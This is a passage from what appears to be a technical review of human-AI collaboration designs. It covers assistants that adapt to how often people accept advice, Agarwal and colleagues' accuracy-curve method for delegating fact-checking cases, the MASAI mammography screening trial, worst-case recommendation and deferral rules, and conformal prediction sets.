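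The remedy is to choose suggestions based on what will happen after she accepts or refuses them. For this doctor, the assistant should suggest the cautious treatment whenever *α* is below one half. Dieckow and Murena prove that suggestions chosen this way never leave the person worse off on average than no help, if the assistant knows how often she accepts and what she does when she refuses.

An assistant that meets a new person knows neither, so Dieckow and Murena's "belief assistant" learns them during the task. It starts with a range of possible people, works out the best suggestion for a sample of them, and updates the range after each action. Suppose the person follows advice half the time (*α* = 0.5) and otherwise makes her own choice, which would be the suggested action 60% of the time. The probability that she takes the suggested action is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%. Taking it is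 weak evidence that she accepts advice, since she may have chosen the same action on her own. Refusals are also hard to interpret, because a person may turn down a good proposal that she can't evaluate. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) therefore models what a person prefers separately from how well she can judge a proposal.

Users can accept fewer of an assistant's suggestions even when its model of them is not getting worse. In simulations of trip planning, *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) found that acceptance rose over the first five suggestions and dropped after the tenth, although the estimate of what the user wanted had not deteriorated. Acceptance probably dropped because the assistant was running out of changes worth accepting.

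Dieckow and Murena tested their method on simulated people navigating a grid where some landmarks attracted them and others repelled them. When people accepted at most 30% of suggestions, the belief assistant did much better than one that suggested the best route, and as well as one given an exact model of the person. When a person acted at random, which didn't fit the belief assistant's model, it did about as well as the one that suggested the best route. If people became less likely to accept suggestions over time and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for when they mattered most.

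They also gave the assistant wrong estimates of how often people accept advice. Performance fell most when the estimate was much too high, because the assistant then led people into places where they needed further advice, which they refused. The doctor's case shows that the more harmful error depends on the task. If her true *α* is 0.25 and the assistant assumes 0.8, she gets 0.44 instead of 0.50. If the true value is 0.8 and the assistant assumes 0.25, she gets 0.50 instead of 0.74. The underestimate causes the larger loss here, but only the overestimate leaves her worse off than working alone.

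People may accept suggestions at different rates. In *Optimal Assistance for Object-Rearrangement Tasks in Augmented Reality* (2020), people who saw the best order in which to move a set of objects took shorter paths than people without help. But their responses varied much more, which the researchers attribute to groups that differ in their willingness to accept help. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people did not accept more help as the task got harder. Suppose half of all junior doctors accept 90% of suggestions and half accept 10%. A model that uses the average rate, 50%, predicts that suggesting the ambitious treatment will make no difference, but the first group would get 0.86 and the second 0.46. An assistant that estimated each doctor's rate would suggest the cautious treatment to the second group and bring their result back up to 0.50.

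## Designing the allocation from measured accuracy

Most of the systems described so far predict what people will do from a model of their confidence, trust, effort or goals, and any of these models can have the wrong form. A designer who only needs to know how often people will be right could measure that directly, but people's accuracy depends on what the system tells them, and the possibilities are endless. Agarwal and colleagues show that, under one assumption, a designer can compare all of these options using a single curve from a single experiment. They call the curve a sufficient statistic because it contains everything about human behaviour that the designer needs to choose the best design.

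### The curve and its assumption

Suppose people have to decide whether statements are true, and for each statement an AI tells them a calibrated probability *x* that it is true. *V*(*x*) is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they are told *x*. It depends on how they respond to that number, including whether they trust it, ignore it or stop checking because of it. To estimate *V*, the designer shows people the AI's exact assessment, *θ*, for many statements and records how often they are right at each value of *θ*.

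The curve is most useful for predicting how often people will be right when they don't see the AI's exact assessment. For example, a system might say only "probably true" whenever *θ* is above 0.68. If 81% of those statements are true, the message is equivalent to *x* = 0.81. Agarwal and colleagues assume that people will then be right with probability *V*(0.81), as if the AI had rated each statement at exactly 0.81.

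This holds only if the wording of the message makes no difference and only the average of the AI's assessments matters. People who are told 0.7 must be equally accurate whether the AI rated every statement at 0.7 or half of them at 0.5 and half at 0.9.

People don't have to be rational, however. Write *h*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) for the chance that someone answers "true" when a statement is true, and *h*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) for the chance that they answer "false" when it is false. Their accuracy is

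*V*(*x*) = *x*·*h*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + (1 − *x*)·*h*<sub>0</sub>(*x*)

This depends on the message only through *x*, as long as *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>0</sub> do. That condition holds for people who use Bayes' rule to combine the AI's assessment with their own independent evidence. It also holds for people who give the two sources the wrong weights, as in Grether's model, or who decide how hard to work after seeing *x*.

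The assumption can fail when people and the AI share evidence. Agarwal and colleagues give an extreme example in which a person and the AI always reach the same assessment. If the system reports that *θ* is 0.5, the person's own evidence also points to 0.5, and they are right half the time. If the system reports that *θ* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, *x* is still 0.5, but the person's own evidence shows which it is, so they are always right. *V*(0.5) therefore has no single value.

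In practice the overlap is usually partial. When participants in the researchers' experiment checked statements without help, their assessments correlated with the AI's at 0.200 for false statements and 0.133 for true ones. A radiologist and an AI that examine the same film probably share much more evidence, so the assumption is riskier there.

### From the curve to a rule

The AI is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*) if it decides a case alone, and people are right with probability *V*(*x*) if they see *x* and then decide. The system should therefore delegate a case to people when *V*(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*) and automate it otherwise.

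In the experiment, *V*(0.5) was 0.62. The AI alone would be right on only half of those statements, so they should go to people. *V*(0.81) was 0.79, slightly worse than the 0.81 that people would have scored by copying the AI, so the system should automate those statements.

Someone who used the AI's assessment correctly could never do worse than the AI, because copying its answer is always an option. If accuracy is all that matters, automation is therefore worthwhile only where people make poor use of what the AI tells them. (Saving their time is a separate reason.)

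The designer must also decide how much to tell people about the cases they receive. Suppose the AI rates half of a batch at 0.24 and half at 0.81. *V*(0.24) was 0.73 and *V*(0.81) was 0.79, so people who see the exact assessments get (0.73 + 0.79)/2 = 76% right. People who know only that 52.5% of the batch is true get about 63% right, since *V* is 0.62 at *x* = 0.5 and 0.64 at *x* = 0.57.

More generally, blurring two assessments together can never help if *V* is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve. Full disclosure gives the average accuracy of the two groups, which is a point on that line, and blurring gives the point on the curve at the same *x*. This remains true when automation is possible, because the best accuracy available at each *x* is the largest of *V*(*x*), *x* and 1 − *x*, and the largest of several convex functions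 is also convex.

If the accuracy curve isn't convex, telling people less can make them more accurate. Suppose people work hard when the AI is unsure and get 80% right at *x* = 0.5, but relax at the slightest hint and get 70% right at 0.4 and 0.6. A system that mixed equal numbers of the 0.4 and 0.6 cases and described them all as 0.5 would raise accuracy from 70% to 80%. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who did worse with a better AI, may have had a curve like this.

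### Testing the rule on new people

Agarwal and colleagues measured *V* in July 2024 on Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They recruited 1,501 American adults, who each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. In the full collection of 41,969 statements, 65.4% were true. Participants moved a slider to show how likely they thought each statement was to be true, and could look things up first. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate probabilities improved their chances in a $20 lottery. After judging each statement, they learned whether it was true.

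The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access. The researchers compared the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false" as its next word, then calibrated the resulting score by calculating how often statements with similar scores were true.

With the AI's help, participants got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by always copying the AI. But they did better than the AI when *x* was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range. The measured curve also looked convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity (*p* = 0.96). Under the rule, the best design automates the cases outside the range and shows people the exact assessment for the rest.

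In September 2024, the researchers tested this design and four others on 2,000 new people. Each person judged eight statements under each design, in random order. In the two designs without advice, people learned only what share of their upcoming statements was true. The three-signal design replaced the exact assessment with 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81.

| Design | Predicted from *V* | Observed |
|---|---|---|
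| Automate confident cases, show people the assessment on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Automate confident cases, no advice on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the exact assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three signals | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The design predicted to do best also had the highest observed accuracy, 1.6 points above full automation and 2.6 above having people make every decision with the AI's help (*p* < 0.001 for both).

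The predictions in the first two rows match the results closely partly because both use the same figure for the AI's accuracy. Participants judged only the delegated statements, and the researchers used the AI's calculated accuracy for the rest. In the first design, the AI decides more than half of the statements, so even a 2-point error in predicted human accuracy would change the total by less than 1 point.

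The other three rows depend entirely on people. The third row repeats the first experiment with new participants, so it doesn't test the assumption. The new participants did 1.2 points worse, which gives an idea of how much *V* can differ between groups.

The prediction in the last row is significantly too low (*p* = 0.022). The change of participants doesn't explain the error, since a curve fitted to the new group's own data gives an even lower prediction, 66.9%. Agarwal and colleagues think that statements on which the AI is confident are also somewhat easier for people. People working without AI help were told that 65% of all statements were true, so the method predicted their accuracy from statements that the AI had rated at about 0.65, which were harder than average.

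The error matters to anyone deciding whether to buy the AI. For a setup in which people make every decision, the method predicted that showing them the AI's assessment would raise accuracy by 6.2 points, but the observed gain was about 3.5.

### How little the advice added

Once the system had automated the statements on which the AI was confident, showing people the AI's assessment of the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.44). *V* is nearly flat between 0.33 and 0.69, so people do about as well on these statements whichever number in that range they see.

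Hiding the AI's assessment saves time. Averaged over all statements, including automated ones, people spent about 45 seconds per statement when they decided everything with the AI's help. This fell to 20 seconds with automation and advice, and to 16 with automation and no advice. Most of the drop from 20 to 16 seconds comes from delegating fewer statements to people. Without advice, the best design automates everything below 0.39 instead of 0.33, because people lose the small benefit of advice on statements near the cutoff.

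Having the machine combine both opinions would also have added little accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best possible combination of each person's stated probability and the AI's assessment was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for dividing the statements between people and the AI. The machine could use only each person's final probability, though, and people might contribute more in a longer conversation where they explained their reasons.

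Advice reduced people's effort. They spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated at 1 than on those it rated at 0.5. But a measured *V* already includes the effect of this reduced effort on accuracy, so the designer doesn't have to model it separately.

### What a fixed human model gets wrong

Deferral rules often assume that people will be as accurate in the new system as they were in past records. Agarwal and colleagues compared this approach with their own on the three-signal design. To apply the assumption, they calculated how accurate people were without AI help on the statements behind each signal, and treated that accuracy as fixed.

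For statements presented as 24% likely to be true, the fixed-human approach predicted 61% accuracy and *V* predicted 73%, while people scored 73%. For statements presented as 81% likely to be true, the fixed-human approach predicted 74% and *V* predicted 79%, while people scored 78%. Both approaches predicted 64% for the middle signal.

The 12-point miss arose because the old records describe how accurate people are when they don't know which group a statement belongs to. People without help know that about two-thirds of all statements are true, so they lean towards "true" even on a group in which three-quarters are false. Telling them the signal corrects this.

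People's accuracy can change even if the system gives no advice on individual cases. Suppose the AI can automate only the answer "true", and does so when *θ* is above 0.58. People judge the remaining statements and learn what share of them is true. The fixed approach predicts that people will get 61.2% of these right, while *V* predicts 65.3% because it accounts for people adjusting to the new mix. Nobody has tested this design.

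A designer could also fix the older approach by running a new experiment for each candidate design, but *V* requires only one experiment in total, as long as the assumption holds.

### Why people underused the AI

Accuracy alone can't separate distrust of the AI from overconfidence, but the probabilities people reported point to overconfidence. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false and 16% of those they rated as certainly true.

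If the AI gives a statement a 0.81 chance of being true, and we assume for simplicity that half of all statements are true, a person following Bayes' rule should overrule the AI only when their own evidence implies a chance below 0.19. With the Grether weights estimated for these participants (0.8 on the AI and 1.6 on their own evidence), they overrule it whenever their evidence implies a chance below 0.33. Correcting only the weight on the AI would lower that threshold to 0.29, while correcting only the weight on their own evidence would lower it to 0.24. Overconfidence in their own evidence therefore distorts the threshold more than underweighting the AI does. Agarwal and colleagues' more flexible estimates, described earlier, attribute even more of the error to overconfidence.

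The cause doesn't affect the choice of design, because *V* is the same either way. But a designer who knows that people underuse the AI might exaggerate its assessments so that people follow it more often. The system could report 100% whenever *θ* is at least 0.75 and 0% whenever it is at most 0.32. If people believed these reports, they would get 74.7% right without any automation. But if they learned what the reports meant, their accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest reports, because exaggerated reports contain less information. The researchers calculated these figures and didn't test the exaggerated reports on people.

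### Tailoring the rule

People differed in how well they used the AI, but tailoring the rule to different groups added little to predicted accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues split the participants into two groups in four ways, by their understanding of the instructions, performance, effort and overconfidence. They estimated a separate *V* for each group and worked out the best rule for it. With automation and full disclosure, the predicted accuracy of better performers was 76.5% under the common rule and 76.8% under their own, while for the others it was 74.0% and 74.3%. Across all the groups and designs, tailoring added at most 0.5 percentage points.

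As with Fügener and colleagues' photographs, a slightly wrong threshold has little effect on accuracy, because it misassigns only cases on which people and the AI are about equally accurate.

Half of the participants is still a large and mixed group, so someone with a very unusual curve could gain more from a personal rule. But estimating that person's curve would take far more than the 30 statements each participant judged.

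### Replacing the AI

If *V* describes people and not any particular AI, a designer can upgrade the AI and predict the result without another experiment. Agarwal and colleagues made such a prediction for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They ran it on 5,000 of the statements, calibrated its assessments, and applied the *V* they had measured in 2024, unchanged and with no new participants.

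| | GPT-4o, no web search | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the assessment | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best design | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases delegated in the best design | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The best design still delegates 13.9% of cases, but its advantage over full automation falls from 2.3 points to 0.4 (before rounding). Most delegated cases lie near the edges of the range from 0.33 to 0.69, where people are only slightly better than the AI. The gain per delegated case falls from about 5 points to about 3.

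The upgrade also changes the effect of requiring a person to make every final decision. With GPT-4o, this requirement raises accuracy by 0.8 points compared with full automation. With Sol, it lowers accuracy by 3.4 points because people overrule too many correct answers.

A gain of 0.4 points is smaller than several of the method's errors in the second experiment, so the true gain could be zero. There is also reason to expect a smaller gain. In the first experiment, people reported using outside sources for 64% of statements, while GPT-4o couldn't search the web. When GPT-4o was unsure, a person could often look up the missing fact. Sol has already searched, so if it is still unsure about a statement, another search may not settle it. People might then get less than 62% right at *x* = 0.5, which would change the curve *V*.

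Errors in the statements' official labels make the comparison harder to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 cases in which Sol disagreed with the label and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that proportion held for all of Sol's apparent mistakes, its real error rate would be closer to 5% than to 14%.

### A trial of one whole workflow

Researchers can also avoid predicting human accuracy by choosing a complete workflow and comparing it with current practice. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden did this for breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two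 read those scored 10. The AI made none of the final decisions.

Radiologists saw the risk score for every examination in the AI group. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images without help and could then see the AI's marks on suspicious areas. The system also flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists had instructions to call those women back for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

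The researchers didn't fit a model of the radiologists, but they expected that knowing the risk would make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk examinations and to miss cancer on high-risk ones. The trial didn't test this separately, because the AI group got the scores, the marks and the new reading rule together.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups. Its main result was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 and 93.

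The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more, but an 18% increase is still within the 20% the researchers had decided in advance to accept. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detected, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (*p* = 0.031). Both groups had a specificity of 98.5%.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarizes the trial's other results. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and the number of readings fell by 44% with AI. The AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm, which would make them cases of overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure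 overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI gives much stronger evidence about this workflow than a prediction from a curve could, because the radiologists were doing their normal jobs and the results include their consultations with one another and two years of follow-up. But 16 mostly experienced radiologists did all the readings at one centre, using one AI system.

### Designs nobody has tried

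Suppose a clinic wants to go further than MASAI and let the AI clear every examination with a score of 1 to 7. The clinic could estimate some of the effects from the trial's safety analysis by Lång and colleagues. In the AI group, 30,464 of the 39,996 examinations had these scores, and they contained 6 of the 244 cancers that screening detected. Automating them would have removed about two-thirds of the group's readings and missed up to six cancers.

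The records can't show how the radiologists would read the remaining examinations. About 1 in 39 of those contained a cancer that screening detected, compared with 1 in 164 of all examinations in the AI group. At that higher rate, radiologists might become more alert or raise more false alarms. A version of *V* measured on radiologists would give a prediction, on the assumption that a radiologist who sees a given risk is equally accurate whatever other examinations are in her pile. The fact-checking results support this assumption only for short sessions, because participants judged eight statements under each design.

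Trials of different workflows are also hard to combine into a prediction. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two other prospective studies. In one, AI replaced one of the two radiologists, and about as many cancers were detected as before. In the other, radiologists who read alone detected 13.8% more cancers with AI support. The review calculates an average effect across all three studies but advises against using it, because they addressed different questions.

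Updating the AI raises the same difficulty. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version of the MASAI software gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for the version in the trial. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run updated software on them. That would show which examinations get a different score, but not how radiologists would respond to it. Researchers could use *V* to predict that response, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, though here too the curve might change along with the AI.

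The fact-checking rule also needs a different objective before a clinic can use it for screening. Even among the riskiest 1% of examinations in MASAI, only 28% led to a cancer diagnosis. An AI optimized for accuracy would answer "no cancer" for that whole group. Agarwal and colleagues' method allows other objectives, so *V* could measure the expected harm from missed cancers and false alarms, as long as that harm also depends only on *x*.

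A trial like MASAI could provide the data for such a curve. Its radiologists saw the AI's score for every examination, and follow-up revealed many of the cancers they missed. The clinic could use the curve to choose a promising new workflow, then test it in a trial. But the curve would be very imprecise at low scores, where the clinic would most like to automate. Radiologists detected only six cancers in more than 30,000 low-score examinations, so a few missed ones would greatly change the estimated share of cancers they find at those scores.

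## Rules that hold for many kinds of human behaviour

A designer who has the curve *V*(*x*) doesn't need a theory of behaviour, but measuring the curve requires an experiment, and it may change with new people or a new AI. A designer can also accept that nobody knows how people will respond and look for a rule that works acceptably well for many possible responses.

### Best guess, average and worst case

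Suppose an AI reads 70 of a clinic's 100 films correctly and a radiologist reads 80 correctly. The clinic is considering two rules. Under the advice rule, she sees the AI's answer on every film and makes the decision. Under the split rule, the AI decides the 40 films where its confidence is highest and gets 36 right. She reads the other 60 without advice and gets 46 right, for a combined total of 82.

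The result of the advice rule depends on what she does with the advice, and the clinic can think of three possibilities:

| What she does with advice | Probability | Advice rule | Split rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs it well | 50% | 90 right | 82 right |
| Ignores it | 30% | 80 right | 82 right |
| Copies the AI | 20% | 70 right | 82 right |

A clinic that treats the most likely behaviour as certain will pick the advice rule, because 90 is more than 82. A clinic that averages over all three behaviours will also pick the advice rule, but by a small margin, because that rule's average is 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 83. A clinic that compares the worst cases will pick the split rule, because 82 is more than 70.

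The average is reliable only if the probabilities are accurate. If the chance that she weighs the advice well is 40% and the chance that she copies the AI is 30%, the average falls to 81 and the choice changes. (Training an AI with a population of simulated partners has the same weakness, since the designer decides how common each kind of partner is.) Choosing by the worst case requires no probabilities, but it gives the clinic 8 fewer correct readings if she would have used the advice well, and 12 more if she would have copied the AI.

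But the worst case depends heavily on which behaviours are on the list. Suppose we add the possibility that she might get bored once the AI has taken the easy films, and read only 30 of the remaining 60 correctly. The split rule's worst result is then 66, and the advice rule becomes the cautious choice. A designer with enough imagination can think of a behaviour that ruins any rule involving a person, so a useful worst-case method needs believable limits on what people might do.

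### Recommending only where people make mistakes

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) proposes such limits for an algorithm that helps a manager decide whether to hire each applicant. The algorithm can recommend hiring, recommend rejection or make no recommendation.

The manager's response to an applicant consists of what she would do if the algorithm recommended hiring, recommended rejecting, or made no recommendation. She can hire or reject in each case, so there are eight possible patterns. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a recommendation never pushes her away from the recommended action. This rules out the four patterns in which she does the opposite of what the algorithm recommends or changes her mind whenever it makes any recommendation. In the other four, she either follows the recommendations or ignores them.

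The designer has records of what managers decided without help and knows which applicants were good, but has never seen anyone respond to the algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess add two assumptions to fill this gap:

- Among applicants who look the same to the algorithm and got the same unaided decision, managers are at least as likely to comply where that decision was a mistake as where it was right. They also comply at least some small share *ε* of the time.
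- Where managers ignore the algorithm or it is silent, their decisions are on average no worse than they were without it.

Let *M* be the gain from reversing an unaided decision, which is negative if the decision was right, and let *m* be its average for a group of similar applicants. Let *C* be 1 if the manager complies and 0 if she doesn't. Recommending the opposite of her unaided decision then gains, on average,

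average of *C* × *M* = Cov(*C*, *M*) + P(*C* = 1) × *m*

The covariance measures whether compliance and mistakes go together, and by assumption it isn't negative. So if *m* is positive, the gain is at least *εm*. If *m* is negative, in the worst case she always complies and the firm loses the full amount. The algorithm should therefore recommend a reversal only where reversing every such decision would help on average. Where a reversal in either direction would help, it should recommend the one with the larger guaranteed gain.

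For example, suppose managers rejected 100 similar applicants, of whom 60 were good, and an algorithm recommends hiring all of them. If the managers follow the recommendation for a random 10, the firm gains on average 6 good employees and 4 bad ones. If they choose better than at random, the firm does better. If only 40 of the 100 were good, managers who always complied could bring in 60 bad employees and 40 good ones, so the algorithm should make no recommendation.

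This is a maximin rule, meaning it has the best worst case. McLaughlin and Spiess also let the designer choose how much to assume about people by setting a number *κ*. The assumption is that managers are at least *κ* times as likely to comply when their own decision was wrong as when it was right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the algorithm should recommend a reversal once the share of mistakes reaches 1/(1 + *κ*), which is half when *κ* is 1 and a quarter when *κ* is 3.

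They tested different ways of recommending on 1,083 people in an online hiring game. Each person made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants. The person saw only the applicant's role and the algorithm saw only one of five personality types, but everyone had a chart that showed how role and type together determined who was good. Someone with perfect judgement and only one of the two facts could get 76% right. The researchers randomly assigned people to these groups:

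| Recommendations | Decisions correct |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Predictive: the likelier answer for each type | 76.2% |
| Triage: as above, but silent on two types | 78.8% |
| Complementary: the likelier answer for each type, leaving out engineers | 81.6% |
| Complementary, but silent on two types | 80.1% |

The complementary recommendations left out engineers because everyone knew from the chart that all engineers were good. People usually overrode bad advice about engineers and used the algorithm for the roles they were unsure of. With these recommendations, they did better than both unaided people and the best that the algorithm could do alone, which shows complementarity with real people, though in an artificial task.

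McLaughlin and Spiess then asked what their worst-case method would have recommended given only the decisions of the group without help. At *κ* = 1, it recommends hiring four of the five types and makes no recommendation for the fifth. Nobody in the experiment received those recommendations. One can calculate from the published shares of mistakes that the method gives the predictive recommendations when *κ* is between about 1.3 and 4, and the complementary ones above that. A designer who cautiously assumed *κ* = 2 would therefore have ended up about 5 percentage points below one who assumed *κ* = 5, and the records of unaided decisions can't show which assumption is right.

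A designer can avoid guessing *κ* by trying out several sets of recommendations on random groups of people. For each personality type, the designer keeps the recommendation from the group that did best on that type. This assumes that people respond to a recommendation the same way whichever set it belongs to. In the hiring game, the procedure selects exactly the triage recommendations. If the assumption held, people given those recommendations should do at least as well as the best group, which got 81.6% right, because the designer has chosen the best result for every type. But the people who received them got 78.8% right. Some of the gap may be chance, but it suggests that people interpret a recommendation in light of the others they get.

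### When the records leave something out

The hiring method requires the right answer for every past case. Medical records usually show only the outcome of the treatment a doctor chose, and the doctor may have chosen it for unrecorded reasons. Gao and Yin's *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* addresses this problem of unobserved confounding, where hidden information affects both the decision and the outcome.

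Their toy example can be restated in terms of a group of patients who look identical in the records. Half of them have a condition that the doctor can recognise at the bedside. These patients gain 2 if treated and 0 if not. The other half gain 0 if treated and 1 if not. The doctor treats 80% of the first half and 20% of the second, so her patients' average benefit is 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

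Treating everyone is worth only 1.0, less than the doctor's 1.2. An AI that learns from the records would conclude the opposite, because treated patients gained 1.6 on average. That average is high because the doctor chose whom to treat, and 80% of the patients she chose had the condition.

To guard against this, Gao and Yin use a number Γ that limits how much hidden information can have influenced the doctor. The odds that she treats a patient, given everything she knows, can differ from the odds based on the records alone by at most a factor of Γ. When Γ is 1, the records contain everything relevant. In the example, half of all patients get treatment, so the odds based on the records are 1. The true odds are 4 for patients with the condition and 1/4 for the rest, so Γ is 4.

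Estimating the value of treating everyone means giving each treated patient a weight of 1 divided by their chance of treatment, because someone who was unlikely to be treated stands for many similar patients who weren't. With Γ = 4, each patient's chance could be anything from 20% to 80%, so the weights can range from 1.25 to 5. The worst case puts the smallest weight on the successes and the largest on the failures. For 80 successes and 20 failures, it is

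(80 × 1.25 × 2) / (80 × 1.25 + 20 × 5) = 1.0

This is below the doctor's 1.2, so the system leaves these patients to her.

At Γ = 2, the worst case is 1.33 and the system wrongly takes the patients away from the doctor, but above about 2.7 it leaves them with her. Setting Γ too high can also lead to the wrong decision. If she had no hidden information and the same records were complete, treating everyone really would be worth 1.6, and a clinic that assumed Γ = 4 would lose 0.4 per patient. Gao and Yin suggest choosing Γ from knowledge of the field or estimating it from data, and they allow a different value for each doctor because some learn more at the bedside than others.

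They prove that, with enough records and a large enough Γ, a system that improves on a baseline in this worst-case calculation will also improve on it in reality. The baseline can be the doctors alone or an existing algorithm. But the calculation assumes that doctors will perform as they did in the past, and each case goes either to a doctor or to the AI, with neither advising the other. The method allows for doctors knowing more than the records show, but not for them tiring or working differently once the system is in use.

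### Short lists with a limited error rate

Another way to assume less about people is to guarantee something about the AI's advice. For instance, the AI can offer a short list of possible diagnoses, called a prediction set, that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Designers usually build this list with conformal prediction. They score each diagnosis by how implausible it is according to the AI's output, then use past cases to find the cut-off score that would have kept the right diagnosis on the list, say, 90% of the time. The rate carries over to new cases if they come from the same source as the old ones.

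According to *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), Straitouri and colleagues showed in 2023 how an AI's list of possible answers can improve experts' choices, and in 2024 they examined the harm such lists can do. For example, a doctor who must choose from the list will be wrong whenever it leaves out the right diagnosis, even if she knew that diagnosis beforehand.

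In Noorani and colleagues' method, the person makes a list too. She proposes a few answers, the AI replies with its own list and a message, and they continue for as many rounds as she likes. The method limits two kinds of error. The AI does counterfactual harm if it leaves out the right answer when her current list contains it. It makes a complementarity error if her last list lacks the right answer and the AI's reply lacks it as well. (These are the definitions in the experiments. Users can write their own, such as counting harm only if she has kept the right answer on her list for two rounds.)

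The AI uses one cut-off for answers on her list and another for all other answers. With cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.70, it would keep any answer of hers that it considers at least 5% likely and add any other answer that it considers at least 30% likely. After each problem, somebody reveals the right answer and the system adjusts both cut-offs. For counterfactual harm, the update is

new cut-off = old cut-off + *η* × (*E* − *ε*), but never below 0

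where *E* is 1 if the error occurred and 0 if it didn't, *ε* is the target rate, and *η* is the step size. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.1, an error raises the cut-off by 0.095, which makes later lists longer. Each problem without an error lowers it by 0.005. One error therefore cancels 19 problems without one, which keeps the rate near 1 in 20.

The proof works for any behaviour. Implausibility scores never exceed 1, so once the cut-off reaches 1, the AI keeps everything on her list and can't do counterfactual harm. The cut-off can then only fall, and it never exceeds 1 + *η*. Since it starts at 0, the number of errors can exceed the target by at most (1 + *η*)/*η*, which is 11 when *η* is 0.1. After *T* problems,

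share of problems with the error ≤ *ε* + (1 + *η*)/(*ηT*)

With a target of 5%, the bound is 6.1% after 1,000 problems but 16% after 100. The same bound holds for complementarity errors. It holds even if people tire, hand over to a colleague or change their minds for no reason.

However, the bound limits harm as a share of all problems, so if she has the right answer in only a fifth of them, an AI that does harm in 5% of all problems takes away a quarter of her right answers. The bound also doesn't limit the length of the lists, and an AI that listed every possible answer would never make either error. The system also has to learn the right answer after each problem, which is rarely possible in radiology.

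Noorani and colleagues tested the method on 50 people from Prolific, who counted shapes in cluttered pictures. Each person saw a picture for one second and guessed a range of three consecutive numbers. The AI, which had a noisy version of the picture, replied with a list. The person then saw the picture again for half a second and guessed again, the AI replied once more, and the person gave a final range. Each person did this 20 times with one of three randomly assigned versions of the AI:

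| Version | Target for counterfactual harm | Target for complementarity errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

The error rates settled near their targets, even though the same cut-offs applied to a series of different people. The AI's list also seemed to affect people's answers. With version A, people whose first range contained the right count dropped that count 5.1% of the time if the AI listed it and 35.3% of the time if the AI left it out. With version B, people whose first range missed the right count recovered it 35.8% of the time if the AI listed it and 6.4% of the time if it didn't.

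These comparisons probably exaggerate the influence of the lists, because the pictures on which the AI loses the right count may also be the ones on which people are least sure. In the fairer comparison, between the randomly assigned versions, people abandoned right answers more often with B than with A and recovered missed ones more often with A than with C, as expected from the targets. But each version had only about 17 people. A simulation of medical diagnosis, in which one language model played the doctor and another the assistant, showed the same pattern.

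Noorani and colleagues conclude that the two targets can steer people's decisions without any model of their behaviour. This is true of the AI's errors, but how people use the lists still has to be measured. If a person ignored every list, the method's guarantee would still hold and the person's accuracy wouldn't change. If the rates for version A applied everywhere, cutting the share of right answers that the AI drops from 40% to 10% would reduce the share that people abandon from about 17% to 8%. That prediction depends on how often people abandon a right answer when the AI keeps it (5.1%) and when the AI drops it (35.3%), and these two rates are a small model of human behaviour.

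### Learning what happens under each display

The "omnimechanism" of Gao and colleagues uses a large record of outcomes instead of a theory of behaviour. An action in their system specifies whether a person gets the case, what she sees and how the system combines her answer with the AI's. The system learns from the record to predict the final answer and the truth for each kind of case under each action, without a formula for why a cautionary message makes her examine a case more closely.

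When the clinic specifies how bad each mistake is and what a radiologist's time costs, the system calculates the expected loss of every action and favours the one with the smallest loss. If her time becomes more expensive the next day, the system recalculates with the new cost, without retraining, which is why its name includes "omni".

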